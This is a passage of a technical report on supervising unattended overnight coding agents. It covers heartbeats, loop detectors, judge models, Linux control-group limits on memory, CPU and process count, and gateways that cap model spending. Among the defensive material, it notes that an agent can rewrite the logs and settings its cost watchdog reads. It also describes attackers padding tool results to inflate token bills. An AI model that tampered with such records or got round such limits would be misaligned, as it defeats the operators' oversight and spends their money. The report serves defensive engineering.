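The operator can use two timeouts. A background thread sends a heartbeat message every 30 seconds with the number of the last step the main loop completed. The watchdog raises an alarm after 90 seconds without a message, or after 10 minutes without a new step number. A long test suite needs a longer step limit than a model call, so the message could also include the type of the current step.

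Killing an agent on suspicion can hide a false alarm. Chandra and Toueg's detector can withdraw a suspicion, but they also describe an older system, Isis, that forced any process it wrongly suspected to crash, so its detector never appeared wrong to the rest of the system. A watchdog that kills on a timeout has the same effect, because its log will show a dead agent whether or not the agent was working. An operator who wants to know the false-alarm rate has to record what the agent was doing just before each kill.

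### Detecting loops

An agent in a loop completes every step on time, so neither timeout catches it. Loop detectors compare the agent's recent steps with one another. Most look for identical calls, repeated errors or an unchanged state.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical rule for identical calls. The harness hashes the name and arguments of each tool call into a short fingerprint, which is the same whenever the input is the same. It keeps the 20 most recent fingerprints and catches a loop within three repetitions. The developers added the rule after they saw agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their older limits, which counted all steps or consecutive reads, took many more steps to trigger.

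Designers differ on how closely two calls must match to count as a repeat. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) requires the arguments to be identical to the byte, so an agent that reads a long file piece by piece resets the count with each new piece. The harness reminds the agent after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failures in a row. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, treats two clicks as the same if they land close together, but requires typed text to match exactly.

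A rule that compares only calls can be far too strict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which any two identical calls within a set number of steps count as a loop. The overnight agent would trigger that rule constantly, because it should run the same test command after every edit. The open-source agent framework OpenHands avoids most of these false alarms by comparing results as well. It flags an agent when the same action has produced the same result four times, when the same action has led to an error three times, or when two steps alternate for six cycles. But it also compares the model's stated reasoning along with the action, so a model that rewords its reasoning each time may go undetected.

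*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests raising an alarm when the agent's state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. For the overnight agent, the state could be a hash of the source files and the list of failing tests. The watchdog should leave out logs and temporary files, which change all the time. It should also compare each state with all earlier ones, because an agent that keeps making and undoing the same edit changes the files at every step.

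| Rule | Healthy work that can trigger it | Stuck work that can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Rerunning the tests after each edit | Searching for the same thing in slightly different words |
| Repeated errors | Working on a hard bug whose error message stays the same | Hitting an error whose message contains a changing number |
| Unchanged state | Reading a large repository before the first edit | Making new edits that have no effect on the tests |

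There is some evidence on how often rules based on repeated errors would stop a healthy run. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a coding agent on 60 bug-fixing tasks and recorded when the first line of an error message came up again. It did so in nine of the ten runs that failed, but also in 36 of the 50 that succeeded. A watchdog that killed the agent at the first repeated error would therefore have stopped 45 runs, four out of five of which would have succeeded. Requiring more repetitions should stop fewer healthy runs. The same data also show why no single limit on run length works everywhere. In one repository, failed runs took 45 turns and successful ones took 20, while in another they took 36 and 31.

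A correct alarm doesn't necessarily rescue the task either. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested a detector called ToolPulse on 90 bug-fixing tasks with three models, for a total of 1,350 runs. ToolPulse combines fixed rules with similarity measures so it can also catch approximate repetition. After a valid alarm about a longer detour, the agent really changed its approach in 62 to 91% of cases, depending on the setting. Yet the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. Some were probably stuck because the bug was too hard for them, and detecting a loop doesn't make the bug easier to fix. Loop detection on the overnight server is therefore mainly a way to save time and money.

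### Loops that only the model traffic shows

Some loops never appear in the list of tool calls, including many of the endless loops that Hou and colleagues found in agents' source code. The most common type they found, with 17 of the 68 confirmed cases, is a retry with no limit. In a project called LiteRAG, for example, the code asks the model for a plan and keeps asking until it gets a reply it can parse. No tool runs in the meantime, so a detector that compares tool calls can't catch the loop.

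When the model returns an empty reply, the code in an NVIDIA template for a virtual assistant adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Each retry makes the request longer, so a watchdog comparing fingerprints of whole requests would never find a match, but one comparing fingerprints of the empty replies would. A turn limit in the harness may not help, because it may cover only an inner loop. If an outer loop keeps restarting an agent that is allowed ten turns, the agent gets ten new turns each time.

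A watchdog can find such loops if it can read the traffic between the harness and the model. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this from outside the agent, using the same eBPF feature of the Linux kernel as Agent-Warden. Model traffic is encrypted, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions in the encryption library that handle the unencrypted text. Other probes record the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. AgentSight links each model reply to the actions that followed it by tracing which process started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and matching file names or commands in the reply with those in the events. A second model reads the combined record and explains anything suspicious.

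In one test, a research agent called a web search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error and repeated the same call. AgentSight's monitors flagged the unusual use of resources, and the second model correctly traced it to the agent's failure to learn from the error. This was a single staged case with an older, small model, GPT-4o mini, and it does not establish a false-alarm rate. Zheng and colleagues also measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each with and without it. The slowdown was 3.4% for exploring a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%.

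An overnight run can easily tolerate that, but the watchdog would need extra privileges to load the probes, and with them it could read every secret in the agent's conversations. A simpler option for the overnight server is to use the gateway, which already handles all model calls and can send the watchdog a fingerprint of each reply without passing on the text.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

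Because rules misclassify persistent agents as stuck, some designers add a second model to read the agent's recent activity and decide whether it is stuck. Gas Town has a chain of three supervisors. A daemon, an ordinary background program, wakes every three minutes and starts Boot, a short-lived AI agent. Boot checks on Deacon, a long-running AI agent that looks after the agents doing the work. If Deacon's last heartbeat is less than 5 minutes old, Boot does nothing. If the heartbeat is 5 to 15 minutes old, Boot nudges Deacon only when mail is waiting. After 15 minutes, Boot wakes Deacon whether or not there is mail.

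Gas Town's designers rejected using only the daemon because plain code can't tell an agent composing a long document from one that has hung at a prompt. They also rejected letting Deacon check itself, since a hung agent can't notice that it has hung. Boot starts afresh each time, so it carries no confusion over from earlier checks. But the decisions in the published table depend only on whether the session exists, the age of the heartbeat and the presence of mail, all of which plain code can check. Only Boot's reading of the terminal screen needs a model. When the terminal software is unavailable, plain code takes over Boot's job using thresholds alone. The document has no measurements, so it doesn't show how much better Boot's decisions are than those of the plain code that replaces it.

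The monitor in *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) judges an agent according to the kind of work it is doing. AutoSOTA is a group of eight AI agents that reproduces published AI research and tries to improve on it. One of them, AgentMonitor, runs outside the main agent's loop and reads its actions and results. It estimates whether the main agent is installing software, running an experiment, evaluating the outcome or handling a failure, and looks for signs of a dead end that fit that phase, such as repeated attempts to install the same failing package. It then gives general guidance, such as setting up the environment by hand, and leaves the details to the main agent. It also enforces time limits and cleans up processes that no longer respond. AutoSOTA improved on the results of 105 papers, at about five hours each, but that result reflects the work of all eight agents and is only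 weak evidence of the monitor's accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that a model can remove false alarms, although it comes from source code and not from live agents. Hou and colleagues' analyser first produced 340 candidate loops, of which 272 were false alarms. A model, GPT-5.5, cut the list to 74, keeping all 68 real loops and only six false alarms. But when the researchers reran GPT-5.5 on the same candidates, it kept 64 of the real loops in one run and 60 in another. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, kept only 41. A judge's verdict therefore depends on which model is used and, to a lesser extent, on chance.

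Small error rates also add up if the watchdog queries the judge often. Suppose the judge misclassifies a working agent as stuck 2% of the time. Querying it every three minutes for eight hours produces 160 verdicts, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 96%, assuming the errors are independent. If the watchdog queries the judge only when a fixed rule flags the agent, say five times in those eight hours, the chance is about 10%. The second figure would probably be higher in practice, because the rules pick out the cases that are hardest to judge.

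A judge has other weaknesses that a fixed rule doesn't. It reads text that the agent wrote, which may include confident claims that the next attempt will work, or instructions from a web page the agent visited. It costs money each time it runs. And if it uses the same provider as the agent, an outage that hangs the agent will also stop the judge from running.

Li, Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches in a way that limits these problems. After each tool call, a rule checks for repeated errors, a high density of errors, or a run that is unusually long compared with earlier successful runs in the same repository. This check doesn't call a model. A model reads a short digest of recent actions only when the rule raises an alarm. If the model finds with high confidence that the agent is stuck, the controller first prompts the agent to try another approach. It ends the run only if the pattern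 returns and the model again finds the agent stuck. If the model is unsure, the run continues. Past a higher turn limit, a strict rule can end the run regardless of the model's verdict if the agent keeps reworking its edits, produces many errors and repeats the same one. *CANDID* adds a precaution by hiding the rule's evidence from the model, so that the alarm doesn't influence its verdict.

With this controller, five combinations of coding agent and model cost 18 to 31% less on 277 bug-fixing tasks. Success rates rose in four of the five and fell by one percentage point in the other. The loop check accounts for only part of the saving, because better instructions and the removal of unused tools also reduced costs. Still, the results show that a controller with a fallible judge can stop runs early without a noticeable loss of successful work.

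On the overnight server, the watchdog can likewise check the step number and the list of failing tests with plain code first, and call a judge model only after, say, 45 minutes without a new result. The judge should be a different provider's model and should receive the recent commands and error messages, but not the agent's own commentary. If it doesn't respond within a few minutes, the watchdog should fall back on a fixed time limit.

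## How does it measure and limit memory, processor time and child processes?

On Linux, the operator can put the agent in a *control group*, a set of processes whose total memory, processor time and number the kernel measures and limits. The watchdog then reads the group's counters and handles what the kernel can't, such as saving unfinished work before a kill. Without a control group, the watchdog can find the agent's processes and add up their memory every second or so. This needs no administrator rights if the watchdog and agent run under the same account, and it works on macOS, which has no control groups. But a fast-growing process can exceed the limit before the next measurement.

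### Following the process tree

A coding agent uses most of its memory in programs that the harness starts, such as shells, test runners, browsers and language servers (background programs that analyse code). *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded Claude Code's memory use once a second during 144 runs on software tasks. Early in a run, memory use averaged about 185 MB, mostly from the harness. Almost all later changes came from programs started by tool calls. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. A watchdog that measured only the harness process would have missed nearly all of that peak.

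The watchdog therefore has to measure the whole process tree. Linux records the parent of every process, so the watchdog can start at the harness and follow the links down. The links break when a child outlives its parent. Suppose the agent runs a shell command that starts a database in the background, and the shell then exits. According to the Arch Linux manual pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, the database's new parent is the nearest living ancestor that has registered as a "subreaper", or process 1 if none has. If process 1 becomes the parent, the database is outside the harness's tree but still uses memory.

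Some background programs leave the process tree deliberately with a *double fork*, in which a process starts a child, the child starts a grandchild, and the child exits. More often, a program fails to clean up its child processes. Aniket_B's *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart* describes this in the code editor Cursor, where seven helper processes gave agents access to outside tools. After the fifth restart, 42 orphaned helpers were running alongside the seven current ones, and Cursor's staff confirmed that the fault was known. In *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, a user of Google's Antigravity reported the same build-up, which eventually exhausted memory and swap, the disk space that the kernel uses when memory runs short.

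Killing only an agent's top process also orphans any child processes still running. Muku (2026), in *MemMux*, did this to three Claude Code agents mid-task, and three other processes survived, holding 525 MiB of memory. A supervisor has to signal the whole process tree while the top process is still alive, because the links that identify its children disappear when it dies.

Control groups avoid this problem because membership doesn't depend on the parent staying alive. Heo (2015) explains in *Control Group v2* that a new process starts in the group of the process that created it. To move a process to another group, an ordinary account needs write access to a control file in the destination group and to one in the closest group above both the current and destination groups. If root owns those files, the agent can't leave its group. systemd gives every service its own control group, so the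 overnight harness has one from the start. By default, stopping the service ends every process still in the group.

A group doesn't include processes that another program starts at the agent's request. If the agent asks Docker's background service for a container, or schedules a job with cron, the new processes belong to a different group. The test database that the operator starts beforehand is also outside the agent's group, so it needs its own limit.

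### Counting shared memory once

Adding up the memory of a process tree is harder than it looks, because processes share memory. Suppose a test runner and its two workers share 600 MiB of libraries and test data, and each also holds 100 MiB of its own. Together they occupy 900 MiB. Linux offers three measures for each process:

| Measure | What it counts | Each process | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
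| Resident set size | All of its own and shared memory | 700 MiB | 2,100 MiB |
| Proportional set size | Its own memory plus an equal share of what it shares | 600 ÷ 3 + 100 = 300 MiB | 900 MiB |
| Unique set size | Only its own memory | 100 MiB | 300 MiB |

The resident sizes count the shared 600 MiB three times, so a watchdog that adds them up could kill an agent that is well within its limit. Only the proportional sizes add up to the true total. The Linux kernel's *maps4* patch introduced this measure, which divides the size of each page of memory by the number of processes that share it. The unique size is the amount of memory the watchdog would free by killing just one of the processes.

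Proportional size can mislead a watchdog that looks at one process at a time. If one worker exits, the size of each of the two remaining processes rises from 300 to 400 MiB, although neither has allocated any memory and the total has fallen to 800 MiB. The measure also leaves out memory that the kernel has moved to swap, so a process tree can appear to shrink while its swapping overloads the disk.

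The Linux kernel documentation's */proc/pid/smaps_rollup* (2017) describes a single file, available since 2017, from which a watchdog can read a process's proportional size. But Linux protects this file with a permission check related to the one for ptrace, so the overnight watchdog needs an additional capability to read it for processes running under the agent's account.

The control group's own counter, memory.current, is easier for the watchdog to use. The kernel counts each page once and charges it to the group that first used it. The counter also includes cached copies of files, which the kernel can usually discard when it needs the space. An agent that searches a large repository can push the counter towards 8 GiB with cached files alone. Before treating a high reading as a problem, the watchdog should check memory.stat, which lists cached files separately from the programs' own data.

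### Sampling and kernel limits

A watchdog that enforces the limit itself measures the total, compares it with 8 GiB and acts if it is too high. Suppose it does this once a second, and a faulty test allocates 2 GiB a second. If one sample shows 7.9 GiB, the agent passes. By the next sample it holds 9.9 GiB. The worst overshoot is roughly

rate of growth × (time between samples + time to act),

or about 2 GiB here, even if the watchdog acts instantly. On a server with little memory to spare, the kernel may start killing processes before the watchdog reacts.

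Zheng, Yang and colleagues recorded a 2.9 GB change in a real agent's memory use within one second, and typical bursts lasted only one or two seconds. A watchdog that samples memory use at intervals could miss such a burst, or kill the agent after the memory was already free.

More frequent samples reduce the overshoot. At ten samples a second, the faulty test would exceed the limit by about 0.2 GiB. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples this often and withholds processor time from fast-growing agents when memory runs short. The system still needed to keep some memory in reserve. Reliability fell when the emergency zone was no more than 5% of memory and the early-warning zone no more than 10%, because agents could fill the reserve after a measurement but before the resulting pause. The best setting reserved 12.5% for each zone, which would be 1 GiB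 each out of 8 GiB.

Memory use is much steadier in some workloads. *VenusRL* (2026) describes a production trace in which fewer than 0.5% of the agent environments on a machine had memory bursts at the same time between two checks, and each burst added at most about 100 MiB. Installing packages caused most of the bursts. A slow sampler would be adequate for that workload, but the operator of a coding agent can't assume that a night will pass without a large test run or a memory leak.

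A control group avoids the gap between samples because the kernel checks the limit as the agent requests memory. When the group reaches its hard limit, memory.max, the kernel first tries to free memory, for example by discarding cached files. If that fails, it kills a process, always one inside the group. Heo notes that memory use can sometimes exceed the limit briefly.

The kernel usually kills a large process, so a leaking test suite may die while the harness survives and passes the error to the model. The overnight operator wants this, but systemd stops the whole service after such a kill unless the operator sets OOMPolicy=continue. Swap needs its own limit because memory.max doesn't cover it. Without one, a leak can continue on disk and slow the server.

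A softer limit, memory.high, slows the group down but never triggers a kill. Heo recommends it where an outside process monitors the group, as a watchdog does. On the overnight server, the operator could set memory.high to 7 GiB and memory.max to 8 GiB. When the agent passes 7 GiB, the kernel updates a counter and notifies any program monitoring the counter's file, so the watchdog has some time to alert the operator or save the agent's work.

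Throttling can prevent the kernel from killing some agents when memory runs short. Zheng, Yang and colleagues replayed the recorded memory use of three agents on a system with 1,100 MB available, when together the agents needed about 1,233 MB. Without throttling, the kernel killed one of them. When a program in the kernel delayed the two low-priority agents, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. The replay ran at 50 times normal speed on a modified kernel, so the slowdown may differ in ordinary use.

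A soft limit that is too low can be worse than none. Zhang and colleagues also tested AgentCgroup, the system that Zheng, Yang and colleagues built, with a soft limit of 400 MB for tasks it had classed as light. On a machine with 8 GiB, one batch of data-analysis tasks took 293 minutes, compared with 43 minutes with no control. Zhang and colleagues say that tasks needing more than 400 MB made little progress because the kernel kept reclaiming their memory. They were promoting a rival system, but the explanation is plausible. In a liveness check, a throttled agent looks like a stuck one, so the watchdog should read the throttling counter before treating the agent as hung.

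| | Sampling watchdog | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After the next sample | When the agent requests memory |
| Overshoot at 2 GiB a second | About 2 GiB with one sample a second | Little or none |
| Orphaned processes | Lost unless the watchdog recorded them earlier | Still counted |
| Setting it up | No administrator rights if it shares the agent's account | Usually needs an administrator, and Linux |
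| Saving unfinished work | Possible before a kill | Not possible |
| Holding back a task that won't fit | Possible | Not possible |

### How much memory to allow

A limit close to an agent's normal peak will kill healthy runs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of one model on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources for its task, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. That rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

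Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommendation prevented crashes but did not clearly raise the share of solved tasks, since most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agents solved more tasks because they could install large libraries and run heavier tests. The share of solved tasks was six percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest. This effect distorts benchmark results, and Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate its limits. It also gives an operator who wants working tests in the morning a reason to set generous limits.

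The overnight agent's 8 GiB memory limit is about twice the highest peak that Zheng, Yang and colleagues recorded. But their runs averaged only about 6 to 11 minutes, and in some of them up to 502 MB of memory accumulated as the agent repeated its tests. Before the first night, the operator should run the full test suite a few times and read memory.peak, the kernel's record of the group's highest use, because a sampler can't measure this reliably.

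The operator should also test that the limit works. *AOS-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark of agents that handle a stream of tasks, gave each container an 8 GiB limit that appeared in the system's records but was not enforced, so measured memory could exceed it. A small program that tries to allocate 9 GiB from inside the agent's service will show whether the kernel stops it.

### Processor time and number of processes

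Processor time is easier to limit because the kernel can withhold it without killing anything. The cpu.max setting gives a group a quota of processor time per period. A quota of 400,000 microseconds per 100,000-microsecond period lets the agent use the equivalent of four processors. If the agent uses up its quota early, its processes wait for the next period. The watchdog can measure use precisely with occasional samples because cpu.stat holds a running total, so the difference between two readings includes every burst in between.

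The watchdog shouldn't treat low processor use as a sign of failure, since agents spend much of their time waiting for a model to respond. In the runs that used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code and its tools averaged 13% of one processor, with much higher peaks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that about 90% of DeepSeek's agent environments averaged no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. Several hours of full load with no new test result would be more suspicious.

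A tight quota can also make correct work fail a test by slowing the test past its time limit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, repeated ten tool calls ten times each with three different allocations of processors and memory. With smaller allocations, the calls took longer and their times varied more. If the overnight agent is repairing a performance test, it could mistake a shortage of processor time for a fault in its code.

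For this reason, a relative share is often better than a strict quota. With cpu.weight, the agent can use idle processors and is held to its share only when other programs need processor time. If the operator gives the watchdog's group a high weight and reserves a little memory for it with memory.min, a busy agent is much less likely to delay the watchdog's checks.

The number of processes also needs a limit, in case a faulty script keeps starting copies of itself. Once the group reaches the limit set in pids.max, the kernel blocks new processes but lets existing ones continue. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a coding agent's container with a limit of 200. Linux counts threads as well as processes toward this limit, so a large build could reach 200 in normal work. The operator should also measure the peak number of processes and threads in the test suite.

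### MemMux and memory budgets for several agents

When the agents' combined demand exceeds the machine's memory, a kernel limit can only slow them down or kill something. It can't postpone an agent's start until there is room, or save uncommitted changes before a kill. MemMux, which Muku released in October 2026, does both for several coding agents on one machine, without using control groups. Once a second, it adds up the proportional size of each agent's process tree, and it starts an agent only if the agent's predicted peak memory use fits into the remaining budget. If memory still runs short, it takes increasingly drastic steps, starting with orphaned processes and idle agents. It kills a working agent only after recording the state of its repository.

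Muku judges MemMux by five signals, each with a threshold set in advance:

| Signal | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of memory to agents | At least 95% of each tree's memory | 100% |
| Cleanup after an agent ends | At least 99.5% of its processes gone within 10 seconds | 100% |
| Detection of escaped children | Every child that MemMux had already recorded and that survives to the next sample | 10 of 10 |
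| Memory within budget, and no lost work | Peak at most 1.1 times the budget, and a record of uncommitted work before any kill | Peak of 7,479 MiB on a budget of 7,500, and a record saved in the one trial |
| Processor overhead | At most 2% with ten agents | 2.7% |

For the main memory test, Muku ran twelve simulated agents that needed about 1.5 GiB each, or 18 GiB in total, on a machine with 15.3 GiB of memory. With a budget of 7,500 MiB, MemMux kept the measured peak at 7,479 MiB and used no swap. Without a memory manager, the same agents peaked at 15,075 MiB. Under tmux, a common tool for running many terminal sessions, they peaked at 15,347 MiB. In both cases they also filled about 2 GiB of swap.

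MemMux achieved this mainly by running fewer agents. It admitted at most about five at once, and memory later settled at 4,512 MiB, enough for about three. Muku didn't measure how long the twelve agents would have taken to finish, so the test doesn't show whether queueing agents gets more work done than letting the machine swap. The simulated agents were the size that MemMux expected, so five of them filled the budget almost exactly. Real agents are much less predictable. When Zheng, Yang and colleagues ran different tasks, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB. A supervisor that reserves too much for each agent leaves memory idle, and one that reserves too little has to step in later.

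The peak of 7,479 MiB is also a sampled figure, only 21 MiB below the budget, so memory could have briefly exceeded the budget between samples. Sampling also limits the detection of escaped children. All ten children in the test held their memory for several seconds. MemMux can't detect a child that leaves the tree before MemMux first samples it, however long the child survives, and it may miss one that escapes and exits within a second. Monitoring takes more processor time as the number of processes grows, from 0.6% for one agent to 2.7% for ten.

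Most of these tests used simulated agents, and none used more than twelve. Muku ran only three real Claude Code sessions at a time, and used them to test attribution, cleanup and overhead, but not the memory budget. Muku tested saving work before a kill once, with a single task on macOS. MemMux recorded the uncommitted changes and left the files in place, but it can't yet resume a killed task automatically.

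MemMux also has no published comparison with a Linux control group, and Muku calls that comparison the clearest next experiment. A hard limit of 7,500 MiB would probably have kept the twelve agents within their memory budget too, but by killing some of their processes. An operator with several agents on a Linux server can combine the two methods. The supervisor starts only as many agents as it estimates will fit in memory, and a control group around each one limits the damage if the estimate is too low.

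## How does it enforce a spending limit?

A watchdog needs a gateway to enforce a spending limit reliably. The gateway must handle every model call and set aside money for each call before sending it. This is the closest equivalent to a kernel memory limit. A watchdog that only adds up finished calls usually stops the agent after it has passed the limit.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, drawn from 21 open-source projects. One user lost about $2,150, and another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code. Khan searched the projects' issue trackers for this kind of failure, so the collection shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

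### Turning tokens into money

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the harness sends to the model, and output tokens, which the model writes. A call therefore costs

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Suppose the overnight agent's model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A call that sends 60,000 tokens and gets 8,000 back costs $0.30 + $0.20 = $0.50.

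Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for how fast the input grows as the harness resends the history. If the first call sends P tokens and each tool result adds T tokens that stay in the history, then N calls send a total of

N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

tokens. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more for each tool result, the input of 50 calls costs $14.75. The overnight agent would pass $20 at call 59, and 100 calls would cost $54.50, without counting any output. Real bills usually grow more slowly, because providers often charge less for repeated text and many harnesses shorten the history. Even so, a watchdog that predicts the rest of the night from the average cost so far will probably predict too little.

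An attacker can exploit this growth by making a compromised tool pad its results with useless text. If the harness keeps a padded result, the user pays for the padding again with every later call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 243 test sessions, and in the worst one the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Sessions under attack cost up to $3.40, while harmless ones cost at most $0.025. Deleting old results is a poor remedy because the agent may still need them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded at only 2 when the harness deleted the history. When it compressed the history instead, they succeeded at 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's.

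### Three places to count

The watchdog can get its figures from the agent's session logs, the provider's usage records or a gateway that holds the model credentials.

| Source of the count | Who could falsify it | How late it is | Can it refuse a call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's session logs | The agent, if its account can write to them | Usually seconds after a call ends | No |
| Provider's usage records | The provider, or someone who breaks into its systems | Varies by provider | No, though some providers offer a separate hard cap |
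| Gateway | Anyone who controls the gateway's account | No delay, if it counts before sending | Yes |

loop-eng's *LoopGuard* (2026) is an open-source watchdog that counts from the logs. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI record each session, including its token use, in files in the user's home folder. LoopGuard reads new entries about a tenth of a second after a file changes, and also checks every five seconds in case it missed a change. It multiplies the token counts by a built-in price list. By default it warns the user at 80% of the limit and pauses the agent's process at $20 per session. It needs no changes to the harness and no access to the provider's account, so a developer can set it up in minutes.

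However, the agent can usually rewrite the files that LoopGuard reads, as Li and colleagues found for Claude Code and Codex CLI. LoopGuard's settings are also in the home folder, so the agent can usually rewrite them too. Running LoopGuard under the watchdog's account would protect the settings but not the logs, which the harness has to write under the agent's account. loop-eng would also undercount the cost of a new, more expensive model, because it prices any model it doesn't recognise like Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models.

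The provider's usage records are the best guide to the eventual bill, and the agent can't edit them. The operator should give the overnight agent its own key, so that the records separate its spending from everyone else's. The operator can measure how late the records are by timing how long a test call takes to appear. Some providers can also cut off access themselves. Khan mentions Amazon's Bedrock service, which can do this when a session passes its budget, but can't divide that budget among several agents or apply it across providers.

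With a gateway, the harness never has the provider's key. It has a password that works only at the gateway, which adds the real key to each call and forwards it to the provider. The gateway needs its own account or computer, for the same reasons the watchdog does.

The gateway's count can still differ from the bill. Khan notes that if the harness cancels a reply while the model is writing it, the provider may never send the final usage figures. A gateway that relied on those figures could record the call as free. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that runs agents under strict permissions and charges the maximum when it has no better measurement. The watchdog on the overnight server can compare the gateway's total with the provider's records every hour and alert the operator if they differ by more than a few percent.

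### How far a late count overshoots

Suppose the operator runs ten workers in parallel. Together they spend $4 a minute, and the watchdog checks the total once a minute. If one check finds $19.99, the agents may continue, and the next check finds $23.99. The general rule resembles the one for sampling memory:

overshoot ≈ spending rate × (time between checks + delay of the count + time to act) + cost of calls in flight.

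Calls in flight are those the provider has accepted but not finished. Stopping the agent generally doesn't cancel their cost. *Orchestrator hardening primitives*, from Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents, describes the same limitation. If each of the ten workers is waiting for a $0.50 call, those calls add $5, bringing the total overshoot to about $9.

Checking every second would reduce the first part of the overshoot from $4 to about 7 cents, but would not reduce the $5. If usage records arrived five minutes late, the first part would grow to $24. To be sure of staying under $20 with checks once a minute, the watchdog would have to stop the workers at about $11. Bernstein warns at 80% of the budget, prepares to shut down non-essential work at 95%, and stops at 100%. Its default budget is unlimited, so none of this happens unless the operator sets a limit.

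Khan tested five common ways of limiting cost on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Three agent frameworks limited the number of steps or turns, and two other setups added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs, while a program that reserved the cost beforehand never did. The model's settings made the runs nearly identical, so they are closer to one observation per setup than to 30. But the reserving program also stayed within its cap in another 160 runs that were more varied.

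One of the five setups that failed was LiteLLM, a gateway that checked its budget only after each call. A gateway is therefore not enough unless it also counts each call's cost in advance. Turn limits did much worse in a related test with a smaller cap. Spending with one provider's model reached almost 14 times the cap, because limiting the number of turns doesn't limit the cost of each one.

### Reserving before spending

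Before sending a call, the gateway calculates the most that the call could cost, called its *quote*. The gateway has the complete request, so it can count the input tokens, and it sets a maximum length for the output. For a call with 60,000 input tokens and at most 40,000 output tokens, the quote is $0.30 + $1.00 = $1.30. If at least that much of the budget is left, the gateway sets it aside and sends the call. If the call costs $0.50, the other $0.80 becomes available again.

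The drawback is that the gateway refuses some calls that would have stayed within the limit. When the overnight agent has spent $18.90, a quote of $1.30 would bring the total to $20.20, so the gateway refuses the call, even if it would have cost only $0.50. The operator could cut the maximum output to 30,000 tokens, which lowers the quote to $1.05 and lets the call through. But the model might then run out of tokens halfway through an edit.

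When several workers share a budget, the gateway has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that no other call can interrupt. Khan shows why with three workers that share 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Every call cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three workers checked the balance before any of them had recorded a cost, so all three went ahead and spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, the workers never exceeded the budget. However, only one could run, because two reservations would have needed 62 units, even though two calls would have cost only 46.

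More accurate cost estimates reduce this waste. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the request in bytes and adds a safety margin. On average, it reserved about six times the real cost. Using the provider's own token counter brought reservations to within about 10% of the real cost but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call, which is acceptable for an agent running overnight. In a trial on a real agent framework, with the default method and a cap of five cents, the program served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18. It spent about four cents, leaving roughly a fifth of the budget unused.

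A quote that is too low is worse, because the agent can then exceed the spending limit. Khan warns that this can happen with reasoning models, which write hidden intermediate text before they answer. The provider may bill for that text without applying the output limit to it. Many of the strongest models now work this way, so the operator should check whether the provider's output limit covers reasoning and, if it doesn't, set a separate limit for it.

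### The ledger in *Bounded Autonomy*

*Bounded Autonomy* extends reserve-first accounting to a whole run with many pieces of work. It is designed to defend against attackers who make an agent waste tokens by altering what it reads, such as tool results and error messages. A trusted program called the Host runs the gateway and keeps the ledger where the agent can't change it. The ledger counts tokens, but the same rules work in dollars. Dollars suit the overnight agent better because its output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens.

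Each model call goes through four stages:

1. **Reserve.** The gateway calculates the quote, q, and moves that amount out of the budget for the current piece of work. It saves a record of the reservation before it sends anything, so a crash can't erase it.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is sending the call, then sends it. If the connection breaks and the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, and the gateway doesn't blindly repeat the call.
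3. **Settle.** Once the gateway has a reliable usage record, it charges the actual use, c, even if the call failed to achieve anything. It returns the unused part, q − c, to the budget it came from.
4. **Release.** The gateway checks the result and any side effects before it passes the result to the agent. It can charge for a reply and still withhold it, which is also a way of stopping an agent.

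At every stage, the ledger satisfies the identity

H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery.

H is the cap for the whole run. S is the settled use of all finished calls, and P is the total reserved for calls that are in progress or whose outcome is unknown. The three A terms are unspent credit. A_node is credit already granted to particular pieces of work, which the paper calls nodes. A_ordinary is credit not yet granted to any node, and A_recovery is a reserve for resuming work after an interruption.

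The table shows one call on the overnight server, with $2 of the $20 held for recovery. The agent gets $6 to repair one module.

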